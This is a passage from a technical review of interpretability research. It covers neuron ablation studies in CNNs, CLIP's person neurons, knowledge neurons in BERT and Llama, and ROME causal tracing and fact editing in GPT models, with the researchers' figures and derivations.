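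### Why selective units can look unimportant

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

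$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and measured the effect on overall performance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly correlated with importance (0.095). In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that focusing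 on them could be a misleading way to study a network. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that both sets of findings can be true. The researchers trained AlexNet, an older image network, on the same 365 kinds of scene, then removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

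Averaging explains the difference, just as it can make a direction that matters only for Obama look flat. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on one scene from 50% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or 0.14 points, whereas removing a unit that lowers accuracy on every scene by one point lowers the overall figure by a full point. Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNet's more selective units mattered less when ranked by their effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but mattered more when ranked by the damage to the worst-hit scene.

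As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. This did less damage to the worst-hit scene than removing single units did. When they removed the ten units whose loss did the most damage to a given scene, accuracy on that scene fell by more than 40 points on average. Removing random sets of units changed almost nothing, a comparison the ski resort experiment lacks. Ten units are 3.9% of the 256 in that layer of a standard AlexNet. The 40-point figure may be somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen and tested the units on the same images.

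Averaging is a weaker explanation for the networks with only ten classes. If removing a unit wiped out one class, overall accuracy could fall by as much as ten points, which would be hard to miss. Backup units may be part of the explanation. Leavitt and Morcos note in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed several units together.

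Even for single classes, a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy on the worst-hit class when the unit is removed. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. Researchers looking for the units a concept depends on should therefore rank them by the effect of removing them, as Bau and colleagues did.

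### How localisation varies between classes and networks

Using the top 20 units for every scene may make the scenes look more alike than they are. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) compared classes in three small networks with the same design, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The researchers switched off a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this 100 times, and measured the average damage to each class.

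The damage varied widely between classes. In the network for Japanese characters, disabling units in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class and by only 0.4 for another. In the clothing network, more than twice as many units responded most selectively to trousers as to the class next to it in the dataset. The layers involved also varied by class. In the digit network, disabling units in the third convolutional layer did the most damage to recognition of 2 and 7, while the damage for 1, 8 and 9 was spread more evenly over all three layers.

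If removing units barely affects a class, the class might use few units, or it might use many that can replace each other. Meyes and colleagues could not distinguish these two cases. They also looked for properties that would predict how many units a class uses, but with only ten classes per network, most of the correlations were too uncertain to interpret. A fraction measured for one class is therefore a poor estimate for another, even in the same network.

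The fraction also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in its last convolutional layer at each step. This spread information about each scene across the layer, so removing any one unit did much less damage to the worst-hit scene. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar but smaller effect. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity directly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation tests only a network that learned to work with the removed unit present, a limitation this method addresses. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), networks with more selectivity resisted deliberate attacks better but coped worse with natural distortions, though the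 largest network tested was fairly small.

How easily a concept can be localised may also depend on what the network has to learn. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers removed more units at random, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Much of what a network stores about a particular person is similarly arbitrary, since nothing in a face predicts the person's name. Results for ski resorts, which share visible features, may therefore make entities look easier to localise than they are.

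### Person neurons in CLIP

OpenAI trained the CLIP family of models to match images from the internet with their captions. The captions often name people, so distinguishing individuals helps with this task, whereas scene classification does not require it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network and found neurons that respond to particular people and characters. A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the character in costume, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider", much as the Halle Berry cell responded to her face and her name.

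The researchers studied a Donald Trump neuron most closely, sorting about 650 images by hand, including some that activated it less strongly. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. It also responded more weakly to people close to him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. A Barack Obama neuron likewise responded weakly to Michelle Obama, so neither neuron was entirely specific to one person.

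Trump was the only person with his own neuron in every CLIP model the researchers examined. They found that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with a combination of neurons instead. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Pence. Which people have their own neuron varies between models, but seems to depend partly on how often they appear in the training data. The famous examples are therefore weak evidence of how compactly CLIP represents an ordinary entity.

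A few neurons can still carry a lot of information about a class. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a simple classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that uses an average of three CLIP neurons per class, about 0.1% of the layer. Its top five predictions included the right class for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% by chance. Goh and colleagues call this poor by modern standards, and the test shows only that a new classifier can use the information in those neurons.

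The evidence for the person neurons comes entirely from their responses. Goh and colleagues did not switch off the Trump neuron to see whether CLIP could still recognise him, the kind of test that Yona and colleagues later applied to entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. Their only direct intervention was on emotion neurons. Raising a neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image strengthened the image's match with the corresponding emotion word. This is evidence that the neuron's activity was sufficient for the effect, but it does not show that the activity was necessary. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) came closer to testing necessity, in a language model that captioned images. Changing the activity of neurons that responded to particular image content could remove the corresponding concept from the caption.

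## Knowledge neurons in BERT

Researchers found CLIP's person neurons by looking at what activates them. In the same year, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the neurons that make a correct answer more likely, which they called knowledge neurons. They found about four per fact and then switched them off.

The model was BERT-base, a transformer from Google with roughly 110 million weights. It predicts a blanked-out word in a sentence from the context on both sides. It has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

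### Scoring a neuron's contribution to a fact

Each fact in the study has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. BERT has to fill in the blank in "The capital of Ireland is __". The PARAREL dataset supplied 27,738 such facts covering 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation.

Dai and colleagues scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. Let $a$ be a neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let $P(z)$ be the probability BERT gives to the correct answer when the researcher sets that activation to $z$. The neuron's score is

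$$\text{score} = a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha,$$

where $P'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from switched off to its normal activation. In practice, the researchers approximated the integral with 20 steps.

This technique, called integrated gradients, can detect a neuron's effect when the slope at its normal activation would miss it. Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 2, and the probability of "Dublin" rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at 2 is zero, so the neuron looks irrelevant. But the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.2, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.4, the full amount the neuron adds to the probability.

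When only one neuron varies, the integral equals $P(a) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off, so the score is a form of single-neuron ablation.

A neuron can score highly because it supports the grammar of a prompt rather than the fact. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. They then kept only the neurons that passed in a large share of the wordings, initially 70%. As a baseline, they repeated these steps but scored each neuron by its activation.

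| | Integrated gradients | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons switched off | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers. Activation was a poor way to find them, because the neurons selected by the activation baseline were active for many facts but hardly affected BERT's recall of any of them.

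### How the procedure sets the number

The 4.13 neurons are 0.011% of BERT's MLP neurons. Each has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so together they contain about 6,300 weights, or 0.006% of the model.

The average of about four neurons per fact is partly a product of the procedure, however, which guaranteed a result within a neuron or two of that number. For each relation, Dai and colleagues raised the 70% requirement if there were too many neurons per fact and lowered it if there were too few, in steps of five percentage points, until the average was between 2 and 5.

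Niu and colleagues later reported the counts with the requirement fixed at 70%. In BERT, the average ranged from 0.17 to 29 neurons per fact, depending on the relation. Since 29 neurons are 0.08% of the total, the fraction is small even without the adjustment. But the count varies between relations by a factor of about 170, which the published average does not show.

The other cutoff, a fifth of the highest score, also limits the count. If the top neuron adds 0.10 to the probability of the right answer, any neuron that adds less than 0.02 is excluded. A thousand neurons that each added 0.0003 could together add three times as much as the top neuron, yet all be excluded. The method finds the neurons with the largest individual effects, but doesn't measure how much of the total effect they account for. It also leaves out attention weights and all computation at other positions in the sentence.

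The count is also for one fact, not one entity. If BERT knew 25 facts about Obama and each had its own 4.13 neurons, those facts would take up about 103 neurons, or 0.28% of the total. The number would be lower if the facts shared neurons. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons on average, but most such pairs concern different subjects. The overlap between facts about the same subject, such as Ireland's capital and Ireland's continent, matters most for entities, but Dai and colleagues didn't report it.

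### What a 29% fall says about necessity

The 29% is a relative change. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, a 29% fall leaves it at 0.355, which may still be higher than that of any other word. On average, then, these neurons contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. Other parts of the network supply most of the probability, or compensate when the neurons are off.

Some of the fall also follows from how the neurons were chosen. The score selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability, and Dai and colleagues appear to have tested them on the same prompts they used to select them. The suppression figures cover only the targeted fact, so they can't show whether other facts became less probable by the same amount.

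A separate experiment used new text from the web. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences. The researchers blanked out the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so the neurons may simply be active whenever BERT is about to predict a particular answer, such as "Dublin", whether or not the sentence expresses the fact. A few published examples count against this explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital were much less active for "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland", which names both places but doesn't say that one is the capital. A stronger control would use many sentences in which "Dublin" is the right answer for some other reason.

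Dai and colleagues also tried to replace one answer with another by editing the output weights of about four knowledge neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. Even the successful edits don't show that the old answer was stored in the chosen neurons, because adding a word's vector to the output weights of a neuron that is active on the prompt directly promotes that word.

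In four further tests, the researchers tried to erase a whole relation by setting to zero the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on the erased relation and by 1.1% on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. Each set of 20 neurons, 0.05% of the total, is evidently used for many people's birthplaces or workplaces, so at least some knowledge neurons belong to a relation rather than to a single fact.

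### The same method applied to grammar

Niu and colleagues tested whether the method finds anything specific to facts. They ran it on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", with the same cutoffs and target of two to five neurons.

Niu and colleagues' search found the plural neuron mentioned earlier for every noun they paired with "these" or "those" and for none they paired with "this" or "that". When they switched the neuron off, BERT also gave lower probabilities to plural words they hadn't used in the search, such as "both" and "several". The probability of "scattered" fell too. That word usually comes before plural nouns, but grammar doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is correct). The researchers conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

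With the filter fixed at 70%, grammatical patterns in BERT averaged between 1.9 and 9.8 neurons each, within the range for facts. Like the fact neurons, the grammar neurons were mostly in the top layers. Switching them off rarely changed BERT's choice of word. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

Editing knowledge neurons also often failed to change facts as intended. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which such edits produced the desired answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

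The study then examined the effects of successful edits using ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP matrix. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, ROME produced the new answer to the edited prompt at least 96% of the time, but the change often failed to carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still stated that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of reversed and reworded prompts, success rates were much lower than on the edited prompts.

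Partly because of these failures, Niu and colleagues deny that MLP weights store knowledge. They argue that someone who knows a fact can state it in either direction and recognise it when it is reworded, while these edits change only one way of expressing it.

This is a good argument against the word "knowledge", but it doesn't refute sparsity. Finding two neurons that affect a grammatical pattern shows that a few neurons can influence grammar as well as facts. A model might also store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" as separate entries, each in a few neurons. Editing one would then leave the other unchanged, as happened in these tests. The fact would take up a larger share of the network than one search suggests, but that share could still be tiny.

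Their results are stronger evidence against the second half of the claim, that the remaining weights have little influence. If BERT still chooses the right word at least 94.8% of the time without the selected neurons, the remaining weights must be able to produce it. Niu and colleagues similarly write that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model". The comparison with grammar also shows that the number of neurons selected proves little by itself, since a procedure with a target of two to five neurons will return about that many for almost any pattern.

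### From one fact to a question in Llama-2-7B

BERT is small and old, so later researchers adapted the method to larger models. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applied it to Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons. They turned questions into multiple-choice form so that the model could choose a long answer by giving a single letter.

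They also ran a specificity test, which the original study lacked. For each question, they changed the activations of the selected neurons, measured the effect on the right answer's probability, and divided it by the effect on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons matter no more for their own question than for others. On school subjects such as biology and physics, neurons chosen with Dai and colleagues' score had a ratio of 1.0, whether the researchers suppressed or boosted them. On factual questions in six languages, the ratios were 1.8 and 6.7.

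Many of the neurons responsible for this poor result supported things that all the questions needed, such as producing an option letter. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's score by

$$\log\frac{|C|}{n+1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number for which the neuron passed the first cutoff. With 552 questions, a neuron that passes for 5 of them gets about 47 times the weight of one that passes for 500. The researchers also removed the most common neurons altogether.

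The refined method selected an average of 12.9 neurons per question on school subjects, or 0.0037% of the total. The ratio rose to 5.6 for suppression and 4.4 for boosting, and on the language questions to 36.0 and 41.2, respectively. A small set of neurons in a 7-billion-weight model can therefore be fairly specific, provided the search compares questions with each other. However, the unrelated questions came from other subjects or languages, so a neuron used for biology in general would also pass the test. As with BERT, the researchers chose how many top-scoring neurons to keep.

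### Neurons for relations

If the neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" are also used for France and Kenya, we can learn little from them about how the model represents Ireland. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons shared across subjects in this way in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. They then switched off the top 3,000 and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects had not been used to find that relation's neurons.

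Accuracy fell for most of the 12 relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the test subjects were new, the damage must come from losing something the facts have in common. The 3,000 neurons are 0.36% of the 835,584 in the 7-billion-weight model. (Liu and colleagues count each output of an MLP layer's three matrices as a separate neuron, which more than doubles the usual total.)

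This percentage depends on the relation and on how large a drop in accuracy is required. Switching off 50 neurons, or 0.006%, lowered accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after the researchers switched off 50,000 neurons, or 6%. They suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons.

Another experiment shows redundancy among the neurons. Across the 12 relations, the model answered 103 prompts correctly with the top 1,000 neurons off but failed on them with all 3,000 off. If the additional 2,000 neurons were individually critical, switching off only those should also have caused failures, but it did so for just 25 of the 103 prompts. On the other 78, the model answered correctly with either group off and failed only when both were off, like the OR gate described earlier. In their final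 abstract, Liu and colleagues conclude that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

Facts that survived the loss of the 3,000 neurons tended to be more common in a large collection of web text. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-weight model but not in the smaller one. If the pattern holds for entities, knowledge of a famous person may be harder to remove than knowledge of an obscure one.

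The relations also shared neurons. The father and mother relations had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, and disabling the father neurons also reduced accuracy on mothers. Disabling the neurons for some relations improved performance on others, so a neuron can help with one kind of fact and interfere with another.

### Neurons for cultural knowledge

Cultural knowledge is much broader than a single fact or relation. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that support it in six open models with 8 to 27 billion weights. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope at that activation. This takes less compute than the integral, but it would miss the flat-slope neuron in the example above. They then subtracted the score the neuron got when the prompt contained only the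 answer options. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on a reading exercise about country names, since these might respond to the name "Mexico" without supporting any knowledge of Mexico.

The largest loss on the main test was in Qwen3-14B, where switching off 7,340 neurons, about 0.75% of those searched, lowered accuracy on everyday cultural questions from 66.0% to 35.8%. Guessing would score 25%, and switching off random sets of the same size left accuracy at 65.5%. The test questions covered education, family and holidays, while the search used the topics of food, work and sport, so the effect was not limited to the topics in the search.

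The researchers again chose the "less than 1%" figure themselves, based on a test in one of the models. When they switched off more neurons, they found that beyond the top 1% of MLP neurons, cultural scores fell no faster than scores on other tasks. Specificity also varied between models. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Qwen3-14B's score on a test of general common sense only from 81.8% to 75.2%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.7% to 52.0%, far more than switching off random neurons did.

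The neurons don't seem to control cultural knowledge in general. In Gemma-3-12B, the highest-scoring one helped with only 29% of the questions Yamamoto and colleagues examined, and these came from many countries and topics. When they searched for neurons specific to one country, removing Mexico's reduced performance most on questions about Mexico, but the next largest drop tended to be on questions about Spain. They found similar overlaps between other historically or geographically related cultures. Entities that resemble each other may share neurons in the same way.

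### Why switching off a whole neuron harms other concepts

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, directly studied how concepts share neurons. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the vector that passes between layers, rather than an MLP neuron, and their concepts are broad classes, such as news topics. In GPT-2, they compared the 30% of neurons most active for positive film reviews with the 30% most active for negative ones. More than 60% of the two sets overlapped, twice what chance would produce.

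They also found that a shared number often takes different values for different concepts. It might average 8 for sports stories and 3 for business stories, with little overlap between the two. They therefore compared two ways of removing a concept. One sets the number to zero on every input. The other does so only when it lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when they tried to remove one of four news topics:

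| Model | Always zero: target topic | Always zero: other topics | Zero within range: target topic | Zero within range: other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the second method removed the target topic almost as thoroughly as the first and did less harm to the other topics. It also did less damage to general language ability. Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with this method, and to 12.8 when the researchers zeroed the numbers on every input. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other topics.

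Haider and colleagues targeted half of the vector in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% of it in Llama, a far larger intervention than switching off four knowledge neurons. The damage to other topics therefore doesn't show that a handful of MLP neurons for one fact would be shared as heavily. If MLP neurons do behave the same way, though, a list of weights can't fully separate one concept from another, because setting a neuron's output weights to zero removes its output at every activation level, including the levels associated with other concepts.

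## Changing one fact by editing one matrix in GPT models

A rank-one update can be more selective than switching off neurons because its effect depends on the whole pattern of activations in a layer. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), whose one-directional edits Niu and colleagues criticised, uses such an update to change a single fact. Its developers first looked for where a GPT model recalls the fact, then edited one matrix there.

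### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", such a model should continue with "Paris". On the way to that answer it computes one vector, or state, for each token after each layer. For a prompt of eight tokens that makes 384 states. Causal tracing measures how much each of them contributes to the answer, and it takes three runs of the model:

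1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt. The researchers save every state and note the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but overwrite one state, at one token and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

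If the third run brings "Paris" back, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Write $P$ for the probability of "Paris" in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability when the researchers restore state $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_* .$$

If the three probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.45, the total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35. Restoring one of the 384 states therefore recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

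Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Indirect effects were large at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, and at the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising, since the model computes its answer from those states. The second effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect.

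A state at layer 15 is the sum of what every layer up to that point has added, so this peak shows where the information is present but not which weights supplied it. To find out, the researchers restored only the outputs of MLP layers or only those of attention layers. Restoring one MLP output at a time had almost no effect, which they take to mean that the information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then added as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

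Ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL hold about 205 million weights, or 14% of the model. Tracing alone therefore identifies only a broad region, which is the same for facts about many different subjects.

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLP layers by restoring a state at the subject token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Early states evidently help only because later MLP layers process them, and this processing is complete by the higher layers. GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed a similar pattern, though the first attention layers seemed to matter more in both.

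Individual facts can depart from the average. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" had little effect. The result can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris in GPT-2 XL using three different prompts, and the peak fell at layer 16, 12 or 20. They picked these prompts by hand, so the example doesn't show how common such shifts are, but if the fact had one fixed location, the peak should not move by eight layers when the wording changes.

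### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME treats the output matrix of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory, in which a key retrieves a value. To make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, Meng and colleagues edit layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect, in three steps.

The first step is to find the key $k_*$ that stands for the Eiffel Tower in this layer. The researchers run the model on short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", record the activations of the layer's 6,400 neurons at the last token, and average each neuron's activation across the texts.

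The second step finds the value $v_*$, a vector of 1,600 numbers. Keeping the model's weights fixed, the researchers replace the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector and adjust the vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that its output still identifies the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

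The third step changes the matrix $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$. Many matrices would do this, and ROME selects the one that disturbs existing memories least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top .$$

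The new matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while satisfying $\hat Wk_* = v_*$ exactly. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector, gives

$$\hat WC = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

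The column $\Lambda$ points from the layer's old output for the Eiffel Tower to the new one. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines which inputs trigger the change. Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so the researchers estimate $C$ (up to a scale factor, which cancels) from the layer's activations on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

A layer with two neurons is enough to see what $C$ does. Suppose that the first neuron is busy in all kinds of text and the second is mostly quiet, so that

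$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 1). Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1/9, 1), and after division by the denominator in $\Lambda$ the row becomes (0.1, 0.9). Its product with the Eiffel Tower's key is 1, so that subject gets the full change. A subject with the key (1, 0) gets a tenth of it. Without $C$ the row would be (0.5, 0.5), and the same subject would get half. ROME thus puts most of the edit where ordinary text rarely goes.

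The key depends only on the subject. Any prompt about the Eiffel Tower, whether it concerns the city, height or architect, produces roughly the same key at "Tower" and so triggers the same change in the layer's output. Only the value can limit the edit to one fact about that subject.

### What the edit changed and what it left alone

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, each with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects. The neighbours share the answer that the edit replaces. For the Eiffel Tower they might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which should stay in Paris. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and spares a neighbour if the old answer stays ahead. The researchers made one edit at a time, on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J:

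| Model and edit | New answer ahead, edited prompt | New answer ahead, rewordings | Old answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one MLP output matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
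| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits carried over to nearly all rewordings of the edited fact and lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by 2.7 points. Fine-tuning by ordinary gradient descent also changed just one output matrix, but it altered the model's answers about many of the neighbouring subjects too. ROME's advantage therefore comes from the direction of the change within the matrix, rather than from confining the edit to a small part of the model. Editing knowledge neurons, a method that Dai and colleagues developed on BERT, changed the fewest weights and barely worked in GPT-2 XL.

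The neighbour test checks for damage to other entities more strictly than zsRE, an older set of questions that covers only a randomly chosen unrelated fact. On zsRE, every method appeared harmless, including the fine-tuning that did so much damage on the neighbour test. But the table contains no test of other facts about the edited subject, and ROME can damage those. After an edit that changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits.

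Generated text gives some idea of how far an edit reaches. After ROME changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model placed the tower opposite St. Peter's Basilica, a detail that was not part of the edit. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned attention weights in layer 33, where attention had its largest effect in the traces. That model repeated the new location when given the original prompt, but it still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. In a blind comparison on 50 edits, 15 volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact as they were to pick text from capped fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

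### What is small about a ROME edit

The edit changes only the output matrix of layer 18, which has 6,400 × 1,600 weights (about 10.2 million, or 0.7% of GPT-2 XL). Within that matrix, the edit changes nearly every weight, as in the 64-weight toy layer.

The update is specified by 8,000 numbers, 1,600 for the column and 6,400 for the row, of which 7,999 are free. This is 0.0005% of the model's weight count, but it overstates how much the edit adds for one fact, because the row is computed from $C$ and the model's activations for "Eiffel Tower". Once the subject is fixed, the search for a new answer adjusts only the 1,600 numbers of $v_*$.

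The edit is compact, but it doesn't show whether a sparse set of weights represents the Eiffel Tower. ROME's formula minimises the disturbance to other keys but doesn't penalise the number of weights it alters. A change concentrated in a few thousand entries might have worked as well or might have failed, and the experiments don't show which. They do show that the layer's activations for one subject differ enough from those for other subjects, including close neighbours, for a linear update to separate them.

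The success of the edit also looks like evidence that layer 18 stored the old fact. Meng and colleagues made a similar argument. They tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position, and edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, the same region that tracing had identified. That comparison averages over many facts, but if facts are stored where tracing locates them, the match should also hold for each individual fact.

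### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran that test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, which is the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers. They used the token with the largest effect. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on a prompt about the Space Needle and 0.001 after noise was added. If restoring some layers had raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

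They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers in turn. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that takes "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6, a choice based on the averaged traces. At that layer the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6.

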